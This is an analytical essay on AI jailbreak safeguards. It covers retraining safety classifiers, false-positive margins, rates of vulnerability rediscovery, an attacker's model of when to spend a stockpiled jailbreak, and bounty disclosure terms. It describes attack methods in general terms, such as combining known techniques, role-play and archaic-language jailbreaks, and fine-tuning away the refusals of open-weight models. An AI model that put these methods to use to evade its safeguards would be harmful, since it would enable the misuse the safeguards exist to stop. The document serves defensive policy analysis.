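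The guarantee relies on noise, which makes statistics less accurate, and a large *ε* leaves almost no guarantee. The US Census Bureau set *ε* at 19.61 for the 2020 data used to draw voting districts. At that value, the formula allows a single record to make a result over 300 million times more likely. The real protection may be much better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

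### Could AI safeguards take the same path?

Dwork's definition protects every record in the same way, so nobody has to decide which facts are sensitive. A comparable definition for AI would have to avoid the word "harmful". One option is to adapt hers by requiring a model to answer almost as it would have if certain dangerous documents had never been in its training data. But the guarantee weakens as the number of documents grows. For a thousand documents at *ε* = 0.1 each, the probability of an answer could change by a factor of up to e<sup>100</sup>, which is no protection. Leaving the documents out of the training data would satisfy the definition exactly, but a capable model might still infer their contents from ordinary science.

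Differential privacy also limits what people can learn by asking many small questions, since each answer uses up part of a fixed budget. A safeguard would need a similar limit for people who assemble something dangerous from harmless pieces, but nobody knows how to measure the danger of each piece. Narrow guarantees, like those for an agent's actions, look achievable. A proof that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon probably requires a definition that nobody has thought of yet.

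Until then, the evidence for AI safeguards, like the evidence for AES, has to come from failed attacks. That makes open testing more valuable than it would be if there were proofs. But people who fail to jailbreak a model mostly publish nothing, so outsiders can't easily tell a safeguard that has survived a thousand skilled attempts from one that few people have tried to break.

A successful attack is informative even on its own if the developer has made a specific claim. Amer and colleagues advise against rules that forbid a system from ever producing some kind of content. They recommend that policymakers instead state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given attacker. An attack paper could then show that a developer had missed its own target.

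Showing that a jailbreak works rarely requires publishing the prompt. The evidence is the model's dangerous answer, which is harder to share safely than the factors of an RSA number, but a tester whom both sides trust can check it in private. Anonymisation is a partial precedent. Researchers could see that the old methods had failed once they knew that outside information could undo them, without learning the name of anyone in the AOL data. But the name probably did more than the theory to convince everyone else.

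## What changes when a flaw is trained away instead of designed out?

Without proofs, developers learn that an AI safeguard is weak when somebody breaks it. When cryptographers break a cipher, its users eventually replace it, and the attack no longer works on anyone who has switched. This can take decades, as it did with the old hash functions. When someone jailbreaks a model, the developer usually collects examples of the jailbreak and retrains the model or a safety classifier to block them. The underlying flaw probably remains, and usually nobody knows exactly what it is.

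### Flaws that programmers removed at the root

Buffer overflows happen because programs written in C or C++ don't automatically check whether data fits into the memory reserved for it. A memory-safe language such as Rust makes that check every time, so a program stops if it tries to write past the end of that memory. The check doesn't depend on what the data looks like, so it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

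Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws, such as buffer overflows, fell from 76% of Android's security flaws to 24% in six years as developers moved to memory-safe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by 2025. Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Its five million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million, and Google fixed it before release. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap this large.

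SQL injection, another old flaw, also has a proper fix. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. He doubts that prompt injection will ever get a comparable fix. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

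Jailbreaks look even harder to design out. Separating instructions from data wouldn't stop them, because the forbidden request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

People don't always use a fix that removes a flaw at its root. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* calls buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because the protections are well known and many manufacturers still leave them out. Rewriting old code is also a lot of work, so CISA recommends starting with new code and the most exposed parts.

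### From thirty examples to a new classifier

A safety classifier in effect scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. It learns how to score requests from labelled examples, without anyone writing down a rule. A jailbreak makes a harmful request score too low to be blocked. Retraining the classifier on examples of that jailbreak raises the scores of requests that resemble them.

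Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how this works at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has updated its classifier mainly this way since April 2026:

1. Staff confirm a new jailbreak, describe it and collect at least 30 examples. They find new techniques in customers' feedback, their own red-teaming, recent research papers and security forums.
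2. AI models work out what the examples have in common and rewrite other requests in the same style, about 4,000 in all. Half are harmful and half harmless, so that the classifier doesn't simply learn to block the style.
3. Another AI agent checks the labels and runs the current classifier eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
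4. Sangfor trains a fresh classifier on these examples together with those from all earlier rounds.
5. The new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any older one. Otherwise the system trains it further or generates new examples, and after a second failure a person takes over.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Sangfor faced 15 new threats in about two months, and the system dealt with 14, failing only on an attack in a language that the example-writing models handle badly. Fifteen rounds take 10 to 15 days in total, compared with 25 to 56 days by hand. In the worst case, working by hand would have left Sangfor with a known gap open for nearly the whole two months.

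The table tracks six of these threats. Three are jailbreaks, and three are kinds of content that Sangfor labels harmful but hadn't yet trained its classifier to recognise. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original classifier | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
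| Jailbreak using archaic language | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could injure people | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Jailbreak using role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Jailbreak using symbolic notation | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

The classifier remained largely vulnerable to most of the threats until it was retrained on each one. Five rounds of retraining on other threats raised its score for symbolic notation by only 11 points, and retraining on symbolic notation itself then added 28. This is consistent with training mostly changing how the classifier handles inputs similar to its examples, and it supports Rando's view that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. The earlier repairs lasted, though, because Sangfor keeps all its old examples. The final classifier also scored between 92 and 97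 on versions of the three jailbreaks that the researchers rebuilt from academic papers, so it had learned more than the exact wording.

The company ran these tests itself, on fixed sets of requests. Nobody revised the attacks after the new classifier caught them, and revised attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Sometimes a developer finds the cause of a flaw and can do better than collect examples of it. Anthropic found such a cause before it switched to a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues report that universal jailbreaks for the old design had taken testers an average of 27 hours each, by their own count. The only universal jailbreak that bounty testers found for the first version of the new design took 100 hours. The new classifier still learns from examples what counts as harmful.

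### Rapid Response

The idea of relying on quick repair predates Sangfor's system. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that because researchers kept breaking supposedly robust defences, sometimes within hours, developers should also learn to spot and block new jailbreaks quickly. They tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier checking the requests.

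Researchers took one successful example of each kind of jailbreak and had another model write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless conversations. The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attempts of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants the classifier hadn't seen. If half of the attempts in each group had worked before, about 1 in 500 of the same kind and 1 in 30 of the variants would still work afterwards. Starting from more than one example generally lowered the rates further.

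Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, including both familiar kinds and variants. With 1,000 imitations of each example, about 1.3% did. The researchers also had a model write text patterns to filter out, which is close to banning a particular prompt. Filtering worked well against the same kind of attack but lost much more of its effect on variants than retraining did. Retraining hardly increased false positives.

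This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave in their dispute with Google over whether jailbreaks need long-term work. But Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so they didn't test attackers who study the new classifier and try again. They acknowledge that such attackers might get around it. They also think quick repair suits harms that take many exchanges with a model but may not be enough where a single answer can do serious damage.

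Somebody also has to notice a jailbreak before it can be trained away, and that now seems to be the harder part. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for unusual requests and retrains itself on them, reaching its best performance on a new attack after a median of two small updates. Ming and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own system, and its detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples for four of their six threats. It flagged none for the other two, which read like ordinary text. Published attacks can help companies notice jailbreaks, especially smaller companies that may get no private reports.

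### The safety margin

Developers also have to decide where to set the classifier's threshold for blocking requests. Anthropic sets it low, so the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and risky work that professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing. Anthropic doesn't much mind if the model scans public systems or repairs simple flaws. But the classifier still blocks a large share of low-risk security work and some plainly harmless coding, so that less of the dangerous work gets through.

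A minor jailbreak also gains an attacker little because of the margin. The attacker has to lower a request's score much further to reach something dangerous. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than it gave any earlier model.

Suppose people send a model one million harmless requests a day. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier blocks 1,000 of them, and at a stricter setting with a rate of 0.5%, it blocks 5,000. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the model gets 100 harmful requests a day and that the stricter setting catches 97 of them instead of 90. The developer then blocks about 570 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That trade-off is bad if the harmful requests are for spam, but probably good if they are for help with a biological weapon.

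Most of the 4,000 blocked requests come from biologists, security staff and others whose ordinary work looks dangerous, because a question about holiday plans never comes near the threshold.

A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues limited how many harmless requests their classifiers could block, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Their system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. This is a rough estimate because it rests on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's later version flags 500 requests per million and is harder to break.

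Hurried repairs often block harmless requests too. The new Fable 5 classifier blocked the reported technique but produced more false positives in ordinary coding, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in June 2026 that users might see more of them as the company refined its classifiers for new threats. Retraining can avoid this problem. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests in its test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

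Developers can also retrain a classifier purely to reduce false positives. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a single mistake could be catastrophic. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts to comment on them, generated new training examples from them, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocked biology requests, which go to the less capable Opus 5, fell by about 85%. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the new version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin.

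### Do repairs carry over to the next model?

Newer models tend to resist old jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less often on newer models, especially within the same family. According to Computer Weekly, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but hours several model generations later.

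The trend has exceptions. DeepSeek's new model was still vulnerable to a jailbreak made for the old one, and a new version can also be weaker than the one before. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study that attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with thousands of harmful requests, also covered the newer Fable 5.1. On the same tests, attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The difference came mostly from single attempts at persuasion, which Fable 5 had almost always resisted. Attacks that kept adjusting to the model's replies worked about equally well against both.

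One possible reason is that each new training run produces partly new weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with small models from 75 pretraining runs. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The researchers used 25 datasets and did three runs on each, changing only the random starting point and the order of the text. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and attacked all 150 resulting models.

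Models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs. When the models came from different runs on the same data, the share fell to 27%. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, even when nothing else has changed.

Attackers lose less from a new training run than these figures suggest. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An attacker with a good collection of jailbreaks can therefore keep using most of it, and the developer can't assume that the new model's worst weakness is the one just repaired. The models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and larger models may behave differently.

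A repair made in a separate classifier should carry over to the next model better than one trained into the model itself, because the developer can reuse the classifier. The training examples can outlast even the classifier. Sangfor trains a new classifier every round, and the method still worked when Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with three other base models. The most durable result of a jailbreak report may therefore be a set of labelled examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to share such data routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members share it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much the members use the agreement.

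### Hosted models and downloaded copies

Retraining never removes the problem for good, but a company that runs its own model can deliver each repair to every user at once. If people jailbreak such a model ten times a year and the developer takes three days to respond each time, the people its users could harm are exposed for 30 days a year. If someone breaks a cipher built into a chip and the owners take eight years to replace all the chips, people are exposed for about 2,900 days. Replacing the chips fixes the flaw permanently, but at 30 days a year, the model would take nearly a century to reach the same total exposure.

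The comparison leaves out jailbreaks that the developer doesn't notice, which may last much longer. Some known ones may last too, and Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. Instant updates can also spread a weakness to everyone who moves to the new version, if that version is weaker, as Fable 5.1 seems to have been.

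None of these repairs reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and anyone who runs a copy can leave the classifier out. They can also remove the model's refusals without knowing any jailbreak, because further training can undo them. Chang and colleagues used further training on public data to teach downloaded models to refuse. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used it to undo refusals in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, with a single GPU and less than $200. People who can't do this themselves can download a copy that someone else has altered.

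Leaving dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data is the closest thing to designing out the danger. An attacker then has less to unlock, although someone who has the material can still add it.

A published jailbreak adds little for people who run their own copy of an open-weight model, since they already have other ways past its safeguards, such as retraining it. It matters more when a company offers the model as an online service. Customers can't retrain that copy, so they need a jailbreak, and the company can block it with a classifier. But any number of companies can host the same model, and each has to install its own fix. A researcher who wants the jailbreak blocked everywhere would have to find and warn all of them.

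## Would attackers find the same attacks without the papers?

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Even before then, it may protect hardly anyone, because an attacker may find another jailbreak that works as well. People in software security have argued about both problems for over twenty years, and they have some measurements.

### Sparse flaws and dense flaws

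In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether the flaws in software are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, a security specialist, took up the question in a speech that August. Fixing one flaw is real progress if a program has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand. Geer wanted the US government to outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and publish them all, though he admitted that this would waste money if flaws were dense.

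Ten years earlier, Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had argued that they might be dense enough to make routine disclosure pointless. He considered someone who is the first to find a flaw and can either stay silent or report it, in which case the vendor publishes the flaw and a patch together. Publication sets off a wave of attacks on people who haven't installed the patch, at a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Silence costs nothing unless somebody malicious finds the flaw too, which has probability *p*. Those attackers then use it privately for a while, at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and the public wave follows anyway once the flaw comes out. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

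*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If the private attacks do a quarter as much harm as the public wave, *p* has to exceed 80%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked for signs that people were running out of flaws to find. If they were, reports of flaws in any one version of a program should become rarer as it ages. He found no clear decline in the four programs he examined most closely, including Windows NT 4.0. Even the reading of his data most favourable to disclosure implied that finding half the flaws took about three years. He concluded that looking for flaws might not be worth the effort, except for research into new kinds of flaw.

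Rescorla's estimate assumed that people find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough. In a later message, Simon suggested that the answer lay in a "critical mass of interest".

In 2006 Andy Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to the version that had introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already there when the study began in 1998. People reported 58 of those old flaws in the first half of the study's seven and a half years and only 28 in the second half. A statistical model suggested that by the end they had found about two thirds of the flaws present at the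 start. So the old flaws were running out, but slowly, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. The decline in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, which Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the data to 2020 and found that OpenBSD and the Firefox browser had become more secure, although newer code wasn't necessarily better.

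Code can improve with age only if it stays in use. In Ozment and Schechter's study, 61% of OpenBSD's lines stayed the same from beginning to end. AI developers replace their models every few months, so repairs to a model probably add up more slowly than repairs to an operating system, except in the classifiers and training examples that developers carry over.

### How often two people find the same flaw

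Two studies from 2017 tried to measure directly how often different people find the same flaw. In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied over 200 exploits (programs that attack a particular flaw). A private group had collected them over 14 years for flaws that were still secret. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery.

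*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software.

The last column of the table applies Rescorla's inequality to these rates. It shows how much harm private attacks must do, relative to the public wave of attacks, before reporting a flaw is worthwhile.

| Flaws | Share that someone else found | Private harm needed (public wave = 1) |
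| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's stock, within 90 days | 0.87% | 114 |
| RAND's stock, within a year | 5.76% | 16 |
| RAND's stock, within 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |
| OpenSSL | 3.5% | 28 |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 8.3 |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 6.1 |
| Android | 21.9% | 3.6 |

Bilge and Dumitraş found that secret attacks usually reach few machines, which makes Rescorla's argument look strong. But his calculation leaves out the pressure that disclosure puts on vendors. He saw no good evidence of this effect, though Arora and colleagues have since provided some.

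The two studies got different rates partly because they could detect different kinds of rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when it became public. They couldn't know whether a second government had the same exploit in its own secret stock, so their rate is weak evidence of how far such stocks overlap. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a patch came out, because people rarely report a flaw that has already been patched. They also missed some earlier duplicates. In 2014, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The OpenSSL rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

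The people searching also differed. Ablon and Bogart suspect that people who build private exploits look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who want public credit. Searching by hand often finds different flaws than automated testing does. In Herr and colleagues' data, many people searched the same popular products, often with similar tools, and Google's own automated testing counted as a finder. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This fits Simon's idea that people tend to look in the same places, although patches also prevented later duplicates.

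Both studies predate AI models that can search code. Linux maintainers now receive duplicate reports within days, so their rate of duplicate discovery is probably much higher.

A low rate is also hard to interpret because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, flaws may be either dense or very hard to find. An attacker who misses one flaw soon finds another if flaws are dense, but may end up with nothing if they are hard to find.

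### How long experts take

Experts can still break most leading AI models, often quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to break GPT-5.5. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security research newsletter that quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks that were "often developed within hours". Some of them worked while the model carried out long tasks as an agent. CNAS reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that the institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak before launch.

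These times come from some of the best-equipped testers in the world. The institute had privileged access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. FAR.AI's testers failed to break the same model, and bounty participants spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak.

The institute's speed may also be partly due to a published attack. In February 2026 it described an automated method that, according to CNAS, made jailbreaks much easier to find. The best evidence that jailbreaks are plentiful also draws on published work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, made by combining simple techniques that were already public. Both results suggest that one more paper adds little now that so many are available, but neither shows what attackers could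 do if nobody had ever published a jailbreak.

Combinations of known techniques could produce such numbers. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If one combination in twenty worked, a model would have about 66 universal jailbreaks. The figures are invented, but they suggest that publishing a new technique helps attackers far more than publishing another combination of the same twenty, which gives them almost nothing. A new technique would give them 210 more combinations to try, and about ten would work.

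The number of jailbreaks also depends on what you count. A hundred combinations may all exploit the same weakness, in which case one good repair could stop most of them. Ozment and Schechter had a similar problem with software, and they counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. Counted that way, a model with hundreds of jailbreaks might have only a few flaws. Nobody outside the developers can tell yet, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many of their jailbreaks would still work after a repair aimed at the others.

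### What plenty means for publishing and fixing

If jailbreaks are plentiful, a published one saves a skilled attacker only the time needed to find another, which may be an afternoon for someone as good as the institute's testers. Attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who probably include most people on crime forums, gain much more.

Publishing a single jailbreak reveals little, and fixing it achieves about as little. Suppose a model has *n* universal jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and an expert needs six hours on average to find the first. After one repair, *n* − 1 are left, and the search takes *n*/(*n* − 1) times as long. If *n* is 200, the repair adds about two minutes to the search. If *n* is 3, it adds three hours.

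This weakens the case for publishing a jailbreak to get it fixed, at least when the fix covers only that jailbreak. Changing the safeguard's design can help much more, as it did when Anthropic moved to a single classifier.

Rescorla noted in a footnote that his calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it. This exception matters more for AI than it did for software. Software vendors find it difficult to hide a fix because attackers study the patches, but a company that runs its own model doesn't distribute a patch, and outsiders see only that a prompt has stopped working. *C*<sub>pub</sub> is then close to zero, so a private report is worth making even if *p* is very small. His argument still counts against publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed, and against publishing one for an open-weight model.

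Developers could estimate how many jailbreaks exist with a method biologists use to count fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If one team of testers finds 40 jailbreaks, a second team finds 30, and six are the same, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. The true number is probably higher, because teams tend to look in the same places. Companies with bug bounties already see duplicate reports, and they could publish the estimate without revealing any jailbreaks.

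### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker who has found a good jailbreak may not want to use it yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, offers a simple model of the choice. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to notice and block, so in the model the attacker can use it only once. If the attacker waits, the jailbreak may stop working, but if it still works, the attacker can use it on a more capable AI system.

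Let *h* be the half-life of the jailbreak, so that after *h* months it has a 50% chance of still working. Let *τ* be the time in months in which the capabilities of AI models double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so it is worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. An attacker who waits Δ months can then expect a value of

2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup> × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

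The first factor shrinks at a rate of (ln 2)/*h* a month, and the second grows at a rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ). Waiting pays until the growth has slowed to the rate of the shrinkage, which happens at

Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*.

If this is negative, the attacker should attack immediately. A jailbreak lasts *h*/ln 2 on average, so the rule is to wait for that average time minus the time one doubling takes.

For *τ*, the essay uses a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of software task that models can complete half the time. It takes the doubling time to be 4.3 months. In November 2026 METR put it at about 3.6 months, which gives these results:

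| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works by then | Expected value (use today = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 85% | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 2.2 |
| 24 months | 31.0 months | 41% | 3.9 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is less than about 2.5 months, the attacker does best not to wait. Prompts that circulate on crime forums have much shorter half-lives than that, if members are right that they last days or a week. A jailbreak that nobody shares could last much longer. If it lasted as long as the exploits in RAND's data, the best wait under the formula would be more than six and a half years, and it is hard to believe that anyone would wait that long.

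The essay concludes that people may overestimate today's safeguards because they see only the attacks that someone is willing to reveal. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence, and there could hardly be any, since an unused jailbreak leaves no trace. If the author is right, a year without serious attacks is poor evidence that a safeguard works, and reports from people who attack models openly are more useful.

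### What publication does to the half-life

Publication probably shortens *h*. A researcher might publish the same jailbreak that an attacker has saved, or one similar enough that the developer's fix covers both. If this cuts the half-life from 12 months to 6, the attacker strikes after about 5 months instead of 14, and the expected value falls by nearly 40%. Attacks come sooner, but they use weaker models and do less damage on average. Someone who counted attacks over the first year would see more of them and might wrongly conclude that publication had made things worse. Mitra and Ransbotham saw a similar shift in timing after full disclosure of software flaws.

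The size of the effect depends on how many jailbreaks exist. If there are hundreds, a paper about one of them will seldom cover the one that a particular attacker has saved. A general description that leads a developer to block a whole family of jailbreaks should shorten *h* more than a working prompt does. A private report can do the same, but neither a paper nor a private report makes much difference if the developer leaves known jailbreaks unfixed.

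An abundance of jailbreaks also undermines the stockpiling model. An attacker who can find a new jailbreak in an afternoon has no reason to save it, because they can use it today and look for another when a better AI model comes out. Saving a jailbreak makes sense if it took a lot of work to find, or if the attacker expects future models to be much harder to break. Developers are trying to make them harder to break, so stockpiling could become more attractive as safeguards improve.

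The assumption that one use destroys the jailbreak is also doubtful, since developers don't notice every use. In the case with a half-life of 12 months, waiting is worth 2.2 and immediate use is worth 1. If the attacker can use the jailbreak again later as long as the first use goes unnoticed, starting now is better whenever the chance of that is above 54%. A careful attacker who sends a few inconspicuous requests might well expect a better chance than that.

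The essay concedes that the value of misuse may not grow in a straight line. If it doubled with every doubling of capability, the attacker would wait forever if *h* was longer than *τ*, and strike immediately if *h* was shorter. The value could also level off, for instance once a model can do everything a fraudster needs. What the attacker gains over using free models may not grow at all, because those are improving too, and then there would be no reward for waiting.

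A jailbreak's chance of survival also falls unevenly. A jailbreak is most likely to fail when the new model the attacker is waiting for comes out, because the developer has retrained everything at once. Some survive anyway, like the one that still worked on DeepSeek's new model.

Finally, most criminals want money now, and impatience has the same effect in the formula as a shorter half-life. If an attacker values a gain in a year's time at half as much as the same gain today, a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months is worth saving for only as long as a patient attacker would save one with a half-life of 6 months. The model therefore best fits patient, well-funded groups, such as state intelligence services, and these groups depend less than other attackers on what researchers publish.

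## Who decides today what may be published, and what do the rival rules do?

There is no common rule for publishing a jailbreak. How much a researcher may disclose depends on which company made the model, what harm the jailbreak makes possible, and what the researcher signed before testing. A researcher who gets Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking can publish after agreeing on a date with Anthropic, but one who gets a Claude model to help with a biological weapon and reports it through the company's bounty program may have to keep it secret permanently.

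### What the developers' terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons, but require the finders to keep quiet. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted. In the spring version, participants had to find one prompt that got answers to five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the NDA. Read literally, "findings" includes even the fact that a jailbreak exists.

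Anthropic's terms are much the same. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a round that covered safety classifiers the company hadn't yet deployed. Secrecy does the public little harm in that case, because nobody is relying on those classifiers yet. The ban on disclosing resolved jailbreaks is harder to defend. Once Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak, the main reason left to keep it secret is that it may still work on another company's model, and in that case the other company needs to know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second company.

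Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, opened after the June shutdown, has far looser rules. Researchers don't sign an NDA and may report the same jailbreak to any other company it affects. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor incoming reports around the clock.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure, but there is also a principled reason to be stricter about biology. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, someone can patch the software, but nobody can quickly protect people against a new pathogen. This is a good reason to withhold the prompt and the model's answers, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that someone broke the safeguard.

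Anthropic has a third set of terms for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. In the version of May 7, 2026, Anthropic promised to acknowledge reports within three working days and said it fully supports researchers' right to publish. But it asked them not to tell anyone about a flaw until they had its written confirmation. It set no deadline for giving that confirmation, so a researcher who follows the terms could wait indefinitely. The terms don't cover jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address.

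Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A researcher who has signed no agreement has no duty to stay silent, so these companies, which have the least interest in jailbreak reports, also leave researchers the most free to publish them.

| Channel | Who can use it | Payment | When the researcher may publish |
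| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | accepted applicants | up to $50,000 | only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks | accepted applicants | yes | only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | anyone | none | once both sides agree on the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | no programme for jailbreaks | none | no agreed terms |

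The NDAs put some people off. When OpenAI announced its spring contest, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report anything. Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Anthropic has written that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market instead. That is a reason to pay researchers, but not to require their silence after the flaw is fixed.

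### What other AI companies accept

The big developers are not typical of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from makers of leading models to sellers of data-analysis tools. They found that 96 of the companies (36%) had no public way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 48 mentioned AI risks in their policies.

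The companies that did mention AI risks were selective about which ones they wanted reported. The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded each of several main kinds of risk.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
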